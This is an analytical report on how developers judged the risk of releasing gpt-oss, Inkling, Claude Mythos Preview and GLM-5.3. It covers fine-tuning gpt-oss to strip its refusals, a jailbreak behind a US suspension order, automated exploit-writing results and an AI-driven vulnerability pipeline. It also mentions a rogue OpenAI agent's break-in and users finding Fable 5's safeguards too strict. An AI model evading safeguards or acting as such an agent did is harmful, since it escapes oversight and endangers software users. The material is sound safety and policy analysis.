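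DeepSeek's price rise should bring in more money per token, but outsiders don't know how many customers it lost or what its models cost to train. Investors valued the company at about $74 billion, which reflects what they expect it to earn later. Alibaba can sustain its losses for longer because its shops are profitable. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, expects the whole group to bring in more cash than it spends from the second half of 2028, but he has warned that new export rules might force it to build fewer data centres.

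Moonshot's financial figures may become public before DeepSeek's. TechNode's *Moonshot AI reportedly submits confidential Hong Kong IPO filing* (2026) reports that the company filed its application confidentially, but Hong Kong requires companies to publish audited accounts before they sell shares.

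## gpt-oss and Inkling: testing a model before publishing its weights

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. The model refused dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights could train the refusals away. So before the release, OpenAI's researchers trained the most dangerous version of gpt-oss they could and tested it. Thinking Machines, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, did a similar study of its much larger model Inkling, which it published in July 2026. Both companies concluded that their model would add little to the risk from models people could already download.

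gpt-oss comes in two sizes under the Apache 2.0 licence. The larger has 117 billion weights and fits on one data-centre chip, and the smaller has 21 billion and needs only 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI ran its worst-case tests on the larger one.

### Training the model an attacker would want

Developers of earlier open models usually estimated harm by counting how often the finished model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object that this measures only the version the developer publishes, and they propose an alternative called malicious fine-tuning.

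They imagined an attacker with skilled engineers and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who could collect specialist training data but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. When they rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, refusals fell to nearly zero and its general abilities hardly changed.

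OpenAI then trained one copy for biology and another for hacking. It trained the biology copy to use a web browser and to answer questions on specialist material, including finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It trained the hacking copy on 264 puzzles from security competitions, in which the player breaks into a program to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI kept both copies private and described the training only in outline.

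### What OpenAI found

OpenAI judged the results against the "High" level of ability defined in its safety rules, which in biology means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It also compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that had rated below High.

| Test | Experts' score | gpt-oss after malicious fine-tuning |
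|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above the experts |
| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory knowledge | 80% for the experts' most common answer | Below the experts, about level with o3 |
| Finding mistakes in published laboratory procedures | 42% for the median expert | Below the experts |
| Finding mistakes in unpublished procedures | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Below the experts |
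| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Not measured | 3 percentage points below o3 |
| Attacks on simulated networks | Not measured | 0%, like every other model without hints |

The biology copy could answer written questions well but was worse than experts at working out why experiments had failed. SecureBio, a non-profit that ran its own tests, found it about level with o3 and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528. That lead suggested gpt-oss might advance what open models could do. But Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out while the work was under way, and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes them as competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. These releases lowered the estimated marginal risk of gpt-oss within weeks.

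OpenAI did not fine-tune the Chinese models or give them the same browsing tools, so those models could probably have scored higher. The comparison therefore gave gpt-oss an advantage, which makes OpenAI's conclusion about marginal risk more cautious.

Hacking practice hardly helped gpt-oss, because the model was already willing to attempt the puzzles and mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching open-source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but someone attacking a live system would risk being noticed.

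OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither copy reached High. Wallace and colleagues accepted that the release might slightly increase biological capability, but not enough to significantly advance the frontier. Three outside reviewers made 22 recommendations about the method. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including nine of the 12 the reviewers had marked very urgent.

### Marginal risk in six steps

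*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes six steps for assessing marginal risk, the risk that open models add beyond that of closed models or older technology such as web search. The table gives the paper's answers, from early 2024, for one threat: attackers using AI to find vulnerabilities (software flaws that let someone break in).

| Step | Question | Answer for finding software flaws |
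|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who might do what, and with what resources? | Individuals, small groups or states might automate the search for flaws |
| Existing risk | What can they do without open models? | Attackers already have automated tools, and need to find only one usable flaw |
| Existing defences | What protects people now? | Companies search their own code, pay outsiders to report flaws and use several layers of protection |
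| Evidence of marginal risk | What do open models add? | No known case of attackers succeeding this way with an open model |
| Ease of defence | Can defenders adapt? | They can use the same models to find and fix flaws |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What would change the answer? | Defenders losing their advantage in tools, or better models favouring attackers |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk from this threat was low. They also pointed out that the owner of a closed model would have trouble telling an attacker's search for flaws from a defender's. Using the same steps, they reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made such pictures much easier to produce and defences were weak.

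The low rating for software flaws may not hold for newer models. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its closed Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers. If an open model could do the same, the rating would depend mainly on how quickly defenders could find the flaws and install fixes.

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss mostly provide evidence for one of the six steps, what the model adds. They provide little evidence about defences, which depend on others, such as software companies and suppliers of biological materials. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they treated test scores as the only influence on marginal risk, although a model that is easier to fine-tune or run could be more dangerous than another with the same score.

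Kapoor and colleagues used their framework to review seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They do not claim the framework can settle whether to release a model. It has no method for weighing benefits against risks, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Inkling has 975 billion weights and accepts text, images and sound. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes three tracks of internal tests:

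- The dangerous-capability track covered hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It tested both the model's knowledge and whether it could use that knowledge in realistic settings.
- The misuse track covered direct requests for harmful content and harmful tasks that involve using tools.
- The content track mixed harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and as text, images and audio.

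Inkling's results on all three were similar to those of other open models. Four outside organisations also tested it before release. Scale AI looked for violations of the model's rules, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including conversations about suicide and eating disorders. FAR.AI tested hacking and weapons-related abilities, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage.

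Thinking Machines also fine-tuned Inkling to estimate its worst-case abilities, following OpenAI's example. The company concluded that releasing the model was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

This is plausible, because better open models were already available. On Terminal-Bench, which tests whether a model can carry out tasks through the command line, Inkling scored 63.8%, against 71.3% for Kimi K2.6 and 82.7% for GLM 5.2. But outsiders have less to check than they did with gpt-oss. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists dozens of scores for general ability but none for biological weapons or hacking. In *Inkling*, Willison (2026) found the card much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories.

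The safety scores on the card measure how the published model responds to harmful requests. Inkling scored 78% on one adversarial test, higher than any of the five open models it was compared with. Such scores are useful to a company building a chatbot, but Wallace and colleagues considered this kind of measurement inadequate for open weights. The card reports that Inkling sometimes complies when a harmful request is framed as role-play. It recommends adding a separate filter, but an attacker would leave the filter out.

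### How much depends on the testers

A failed attempt to make a model dangerous does not prove that others would fail too. Wallace and colleagues list several ways their attempt might have fallen short. Their training sets were small, and the hacking set contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. They used fairly simple supporting software, though other researchers had improved results by having several agents divide a task. They also did not try teaching gpt-oss the biology that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data as a safeguard. Other researchers have studied this kind of filtering in more depth.

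OpenAI did test some alternative methods for hacking. Training the model to imitate successful solutions, or having it choose the best of several possible next steps, never added more than four percentage points. OpenAI had probably come close to what these particular methods could achieve in 2025, but we can infer little from this about methods invented later.

Tools invented after a model's release are a problem because the weights will still be available to use with them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a comparison at the time of release cannot settle how much harm will follow. It advises developers to test again after any material change in training methods, tools or agent abilities. Once the weights are published, developers can use new test results to warn defenders and inform the next release, but they can no longer withhold the model.

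A poor estimate for gpt-oss becomes less important as newer open models replace it, because someone with better tools in late 2026 could apply them to a newer model and would probably get further than with gpt-oss. This holds only if someone tests the newer models well.

### How small steps add up

Suppose developers agree to publish a model only if it raises the risk from open models by no more than 10%. Eight releases that each raised the risk by the full 10% would more than double it, even though every developer had followed the rule. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* points out that a company could also split one large advance into several small ones, and that having more developers means more releases in the same period.

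OpenAI compared gpt-oss with the open models of mid-2025, and Thinking Machines compared Inkling with those of mid-2026. Neither comparison measures how much the risk grew over that year, but general test scores show how much more capable open models became.

| Test | gpt-oss, August 2025 | Inkling, July 2026 | Best other open model on Inkling's card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, difficult academic questions, without tools | 14.9% | 29.7% | 40.1% (GLM 5.2) |
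| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 80.1% | 87.2% | 91.1% (Kimi K2.6) |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing real software | 62.4% | 77.6% | 80.6% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |

The companies ran these tests with somewhat different set-ups, and none of the tests measures danger directly. Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (Reasoning, Max Effort) vs. gpt-oss-120b (high)* scores both models on the same index and shows a larger gap, with 40 points for the DeepSeek model and 12 for gpt-oss. On a harder version of Terminal-Bench, DeepSeek's model scored 27% and gpt-oss zero. About a year earlier, Artificial Analysis (2025) had ranked gpt-oss as the leading American open model, though it was already behind one of Alibaba's models.

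Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI warn that a series of open releases could reach High or beyond without any single large jump, and they recommend considering absolute risk as well. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns that small, acceptable increases in risk can add up to a large one. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge an open model only against the previous one.

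In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) ask developers to state whether they are comparing a model with a world without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, or with the most dangerous models already available. Developers need the older, fixed baseline to see how far risk has risen in total, and the current one to see whether withholding a particular model would achieve anything.

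OpenAI can answer the objection for gpt-oss because the model also stayed below High, a limit that did not depend on what rivals had published. But Wallace and colleagues think even small open models could reach High if progress continues at a similar pace. OpenAI's rules also allow it to reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a model at High without comparable ones, provided the reduction does not meaningfully increase overall risk. OpenAI must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

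In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks take competitors' models into account in some way. Williams and colleagues doubt that matching a less careful rival leaves the total risk unchanged, because a criminal might not know about the rival's model, or might do more harm by using both. They add that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules by pointing out that a competitor had caused more deaths.

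Supporters of open models reply that much of the protection can come from outside the model. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* cites social media companies moderating content, security firms fixing flaws and suppliers controlling the ingredients of weapons. These defences could offset some of the added capability, but neither OpenAI's nor Thinking Machines' tests measured how well they work.

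Withholding gpt-oss would also have done little to limit access to similar capabilities. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable open models within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations. Transformer treats this as a reason for common standards, since a company that judges its own release against a changing baseline has no outside check. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that British and American government bodies regard restricting open releases as one of the strongest safeguards, but that no clear procedure exists for deciding when to do so.

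Thinking Machines says that finding a model does not advance dangerous capabilities is "important but not sufficient". It also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. For more powerful models, it proposes widening access in stages, starting with vetted defenders, then allowing monitored public use, and perhaps eventually releasing the weights. At each stage, the developer would check whether defences had improved enough to continue.

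The company has not yet said what evidence would justify moving to the next stage or stopping. Inkling's release did not test the plan either, because the model's weights and hosted fine-tuning were both available at launch, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

### What the two companies sell

OpenAI sells ChatGPT subscriptions and access to its closed models. gpt-oss performed nearly as well as one of those models, o4-mini, on many tests, so giving it away could have cost OpenAI some sales. But customers could already download Chinese models of similar ability, which reduced both the sales OpenAI stood to lose and the marginal risk of publishing gpt-oss. OpenAI kept its best models closed, including GPT-5, which it launched two days after gpt-oss.

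Thinking Machines sells Tinker, a service for fine-tuning models on its computers. At full precision, Inkling needs sixteen of Nvidia's H200 chips, which would cost about $420,000 a year at $3 per chip per hour. A company that wants to adapt the model for a few days has good reason to pay for Tinker instead. But Inkling's Apache licence lets competitors offer the same service without paying Thinking Machines, whereas Moonshot requires an agreement from large hosts of Kimi K3.

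Thinking Machines also recommends hosted fine-tuning as one of the stages before releasing a model's weights, because the provider can monitor customers and cut them off. The company therefore has a commercial interest in its own safety advice, although hosting does give the provider more control. It has also benefited from other companies' open releases. Axios reports that it used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the final phase of Inkling's training.

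## Claude Mythos Preview: a model withheld from the public

Thinking Machines proposed that developers of more powerful models start by giving them to vetted defenders. Anthropic had done this three months earlier. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software and writing exploits, which are programs that use such flaws to break in. Anthropic said it had no plans for a general release. It gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model.

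### Who got access

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got the model. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups and offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $125 per million output tokens. That is two and a half times what Anthropic later charged for its public model Fable 5. Partners sent their requests through Anthropic or a cloud company, so they never received the weights.

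On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members. The next week the company launched Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners and Fable 5 for everyone, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Many users found Fable 5's safeguards against hacking requests too strict.

OpenAI relied more on checking users than on withholding a model. In April it publicly released GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview in some hacking tests. Under Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for security workers that it had started in February, its models refused fewer requests from people who verified their identity. Individuals could apply, whereas Anthropic picked the first Glasswing members itself. The two companies' approaches have since become more similar. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that both require registration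 for their models with the strongest hacking skills. In October Anthropic opened three tiers of access that security teams can apply for, including access to a newer Mythos model.

### The tests behind the decision

Anthropic was most worried about exploits, which are complete attacks that take advantage of software flaws. A browser or operating system has several layers of protection, so an attacker may have to combine several flaws to get through. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's skill at building such attacks as a main reason for its limited release.

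The clearest evidence comes from *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked models to write exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser that its developer, Mozilla, had already fixed. Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. In another test, models tried to crash about a thousand open-source programs, and the researchers graded each crash from 1, a basic crash, to 5, full control over what the program does. Opus 4.6's highest result was a single crash at level 3, and Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten programs.

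To look for unknown flaws, the researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated system and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, looked for possible flaws and ran the program to test them. Many copies worked at once, each starting from a different file, and a final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and worth pursuing. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000. In those runs, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely, as well as several dozen lesser problems.

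A flaw in the video software FFmpeg is an example of what older tools miss. FFmpeg divides each frame into slices and used the number 65,535 to mark areas that belong to no slice. If someone builds a frame with 65,536 slices, one real slice gets that number, and the program mistakes it for an empty area and writes outside its own memory. Real videos have a handful of slices per frame. Automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without triggering the flaw, though someone reading the code could work it out. Carlini and colleagues thought this flaw would be hard to exploit.

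Anthropic's Mythos Preview reportedly became skilled at hacking through general improvements in coding and reasoning, without being trained specifically for it. If so, any developer trying to build a better programming assistant may end up with a similar model, which limits how long one company can keep the ability to itself.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to take over a simulated company network from start to finish. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it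 would succeed against a well-defended company. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that a month later, a newer version completed the attack on the same network in six of ten attempts and on a second network in three of ten.

### Many flaws found, few fixed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Partners don't have to publish what they fix, so there is no overall count of fixes.

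Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source software projects. The model found 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws rated serious and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 of those were serious. At that rate, about 3,900 of the 6,202 would be serious.

Fixing them was much slower. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives figures published in June. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), written for the security firm VulnCheck, reviews Anthropic's public ledger about five months after the launch.

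| Count | Flaws reported to maintainers | Of these, fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| About September | 2,298 | 202 | 9% |

The total for September adds the fixed flaws to those still waiting, and leaves out reports that Anthropic withdrew.

Anthropic gives several reasons for the low numbers. People have to confirm each flaw before reporting it, and the maintainers of open-source projects are often volunteers who were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written reports. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Maintainers also fix some flaws without announcing it, so the ledger probably omits some fixes. Companies that can change their own code fix flaws faster. In three weeks, customers of a new Anthropic security tool fixed over 2,100 flaws using Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy.

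### How long the head start lasts

As with GPT-2, withholding a model gives defenders time only until someone else releases a similarly capable one. Competitors therefore determine how long defenders have, and researchers have tried to estimate that time from the gap between open and closed models.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave models 70 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. AISI compared each open model's release date with that of an earlier closed model that had similar results. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6 from February. In the simulated networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI concluded that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. AISI did not tune its set-up for the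 open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

Two other estimates measure the gap in general ability. Mozilla reports that the research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, finds an average gap of about four months. Mozilla's own estimate is 4.4 months, based on data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model fails half the time. Mozilla estimates that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models. At that rate, it grows about 1.74-fold in 4.4 months, so when the best closed model can handle 12-hour tasks, the best open one should manage about seven hours. Open models have been improving faster, doubling their task length every 3.9 months, but Mozilla describes its calculation as simplified, and such trends may not last.

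| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, separate tasks | Hacking skills | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | Long attacks with many steps | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability | About 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3 | Announcement of one to published weights of the other | 143 days, or 4.7 months |

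AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published 111 days after the Mythos announcement, matched part of that jump. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 took over the 32-step network in one of ten attempts. But K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of exploit on any of 41 browser flaws, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20.

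GLM-5.3 came closer. Z.ai announced it on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The 143 days in the table run from 7 April to 28 August. In September, Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) and concluded that models with such abilities "have now arrived".

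That is a short time for repairing software. Anthropic's disclosure rules allow up to 135 days between reporting a flaw and publishing its details, and the whole head start was barely longer than that. Organisations that joined on 2 June had 87 days, less than the 90 a maintainer normally gets to produce a fix. Around the time the GLM-5.3 weights came out, Anthropic's ledger listed 202 repaired open-source flaws out of 26,153 findings. The head start probably helped Glasswing's large companies more, some of which had used the model for several weeks before the announcement and could fix their own products.

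### Objections to Glasswing

The policy institute IAPS describes Glasswing in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* as limiting the model to "a few major technology companies". Most organisations that attackers target are not among them. According to the reporters Baptista and Chen, Z.ai used this to promote GLM-5.3 at its launch, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers need such tools too.

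Anthropic's partners make operating systems, browsers and network equipment that billions of people use, so a fix by one of them also protects customers who never used the model. This helps a hospital that installs updates promptly, but it does less for a hospital that runs old equipment or a small company that writes its own software. Anthropic also let open-source maintainers apply for access and shared some of its search tools with qualifying customers, who had to use them with its weaker public models.

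The security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he rejects the common view that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and criticizes Anthropic for asking for trust instead of releasing details. Others pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests and that releasing it to the public caused no disaster. Epoch AI examined this argument in June.

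According to jc-aiwiki's summary of Epoch's article, several early comparisons used an older version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5. The version that Glasswing partners received was much stronger at building exploits, but its advantage in finding flaws was less clear. So Schneier may be largely right about finding flaws, but Anthropic withheld the model mainly because of its ability to exploit them.

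Outsiders have trouble checking any of this because describing an unfixed flaw would help attackers. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge the problem and, as a partial remedy, published a hash of the report for some flaws. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and altering the document changes the code completely. When Anthropic releases the full report, readers can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company had the same text in April. This proves that Anthropic did not invent the finding afterwards, but not that the flaw was serious.

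The ledger allows a better check, with mixed results. Garrity compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude had rated 91.5% of them serious, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. He also noticed that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 repaired flaws when the ledger showed 202. In June, however, VulnCheck had credited Anthropic with being the first to do this work publicly enough for anyone to examine it. Anthropic has drawn more criticism than OpenAI partly because OpenAI's programme produced no comparable record.

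Another question is who should hold this information. Roughly 23,000 of Anthropic's findings had not reached the ledger by September. Many may be trivial or wrong, but the rest are a private list of ways to attack widely used software, and one company decides which to report first. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually take over this work.

### The US order to suspend access

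On 12 June 2026, days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to the models. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented. A US official confirmed the letter to Bloomberg Government. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers because it saw no other way to be sure of complying.

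Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic says the method amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it exposed only minor problems that other public models could also find. The company supports a government power to block unsafe models under a law with clear technical standards, but says the standard used for this order would stop every developer from releasing anything new.

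On 26 June the Commerce Secretary allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to about 100 vetted US organisations, many of them Glasswing members, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Fable 5 was back worldwide by 1 July. For those two weeks, the order kept Mythos 5 from defenders as well as possible attackers.

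The government could get this done within hours because Anthropic controlled access to the weights. It could not do the same with GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone could download that month. SecureWorld argues that open models like GLM-5.2 undercut the case for restricting Mythos. The AISI results support this argument only in part, since GLM-5.2 was about as capable as closed models from February or earlier.

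### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

A developer could go further than Anthropic did with Mythos Preview and give no outsiders access. That would prevent outsiders from misusing the model unless someone stole the weights, but the developer's own staff would still run it, often as an agent with access to real systems, where it could do damage. According to Baptista and Chen, a rogue OpenAI agent carried out the break-in that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate.

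An internal-only policy also loses the benefits of Glasswing, which let partners repair their software with Mythos Preview and let AISI test the model and publish the results. If a company uses a stronger model only for its own research, defenders get no head start, and the public may not learn what the model can do until a competitor releases something similar. The company could still let government testers evaluate the model without selling access to anyone.

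## GLM-5.3: publishing the weights of a model that can hack

In August 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, also had a model that was unusually good at hacking, and decided to publish its weights for anyone to download. It announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights until 28 August so that it and selected partners could test the model and strengthen its safeguards. Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly delaying the release of weights for safety reasons.

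Z.ai is a small business with a high market value. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), puts its 2025 revenue at $105 million and its value in July 2026 at about $65 billion, roughly ten times its value when it listed in Hong Kong in January. Z.ai sells coding subscriptions for $18 to $168 a month and charges developers by the token. Its free models have brought it attention abroad. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* links a steep rise in Z.ai's shares by late June to interest in its previous model, GLM-5.2, though the shares fell 3.6% on the day Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

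### The model and how Z.ai trained it

GLM-5.3 has 700 billion weights according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, and 753 billion according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The first figure is probably a rounded version of the second, because both reports describe the base model that Z.ai had already used for GLM-5.2.

The model uses only 40 billion of its weights for each token, which makes it faster to run, but all the weights have to be in memory. At one byte each, they fit comfortably on eight of Nvidia's H200 chips. At $3 per chip per hour, running a private copy for a weekend would cost about $1,150.

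Z.ai had not named a licence for GLM-5.3 when it announced the model. It had published GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence, and it used the same licence for GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion weights. Hosting providers can therefore sell access to GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 Flash without paying Z.ai.

All of GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 came from further training. Z.ai called the model's hacking skills "emergent" in the title of its announcement, but it had trained for some of them by giving the model practice at security tasks and rewarding it for finding flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the model also improved unexpectedly at exploiting flaws, more than doubling GLM-5.2's score.

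OpenAI had tried similar training with gpt-oss a year earlier, but the hacking practice hardly helped. Z.ai started from a stronger model and used far more varied training tasks, so many that its developers had agents build some of them. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so another group with enough money and skill could have attempted the same training. An evaluation of GLM-5.2 as published would not have measured how well it could hack after such training.

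### Z.ai's case for publishing

Z.ai argued that a few owners of closed models should not control the tools that small security teams and open-source developers need. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," the company wrote in a post quoted by Axios. It promised to audit selected open-source projects, give their maintainers access to its models and add code auditing to its programming tool. It also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026).

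*Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) reports that Z.ai worked with two universities and several Chinese security firms, including Qi An Xin and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, and found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects. Some were in Android, Windows and macOS. That report describes more than 1,000 of the flaws as medium to high risk, while Axios describes more than 1,000 as high or critical.

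A service like OpenVuln can help small teams without anyone publishing the weights, though. Publishing them matters most to defenders who can't send their code or records to an outside company, or whose legitimate requests a closed model refuses. Z.ai's plan to give only verified users the most sensitive security functions was also hard to reconcile with an open release, because Z.ai can enforce this only on its own servers. It acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

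### How well GLM-5.3 can hack

Z.ai compared its model with closed ones on two public tests. In one, CyberGym, a model must find known flaws in source code and prove them by triggering an error. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly above Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8%. The score is less impressive than it sounds because finding a known flaw is easier than discovering a new one. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) points out that when CyberGym's creators looked for new flaws, they got 759 crashes, and human review found only nine previously unknown vulnerabilities among them.

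ExploitBench measures how far a model can get in exploiting a known flaw. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model receives a faulty version of V8 and the fix, then builds the most powerful exploit it can. It earns points for 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to taking full control of the program.

| Model | ExploitBench score | Who reported it |
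|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | CAISI, July |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | CAISI, July |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | CAISI, July |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | Z.ai |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | CAISI, July |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.5% | Z.ai |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 78.0% | Z.ai |

These scores come from different set-ups. Z.ai listed GLM-5.2 at 24.4%, three points above CAISI's figure, so Mythos Preview might also score a little higher in Z.ai's set-up. Even so, GLM-5.3 seems close to Mythos Preview at building exploits but well behind the newest closed models. It was also far behind Mythos 5 in Z.ai's timed test of attack development. In two hours, GLM-5.3 finished 105 tasks and Mythos 5 finished 181. In six hours, GLM-5.3 finished 130, a gain of 25, and Mythos 5 finished 247, a gain of 66.

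Comparing GLM-5.3 with Kimi K3 best shows what GLM-5.3 added to existing open models. Both score 60 on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability, but GLM-5.3 scores 22 points higher on ExploitBench, so a test of general ability would not have revealed how much more dangerous it was. NIST reports that K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack on a company network, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 may be weak at hacking because Moonshot distilled it from Claude, whose filters block advanced hacking requests. Moonshot denies distilling Claude.

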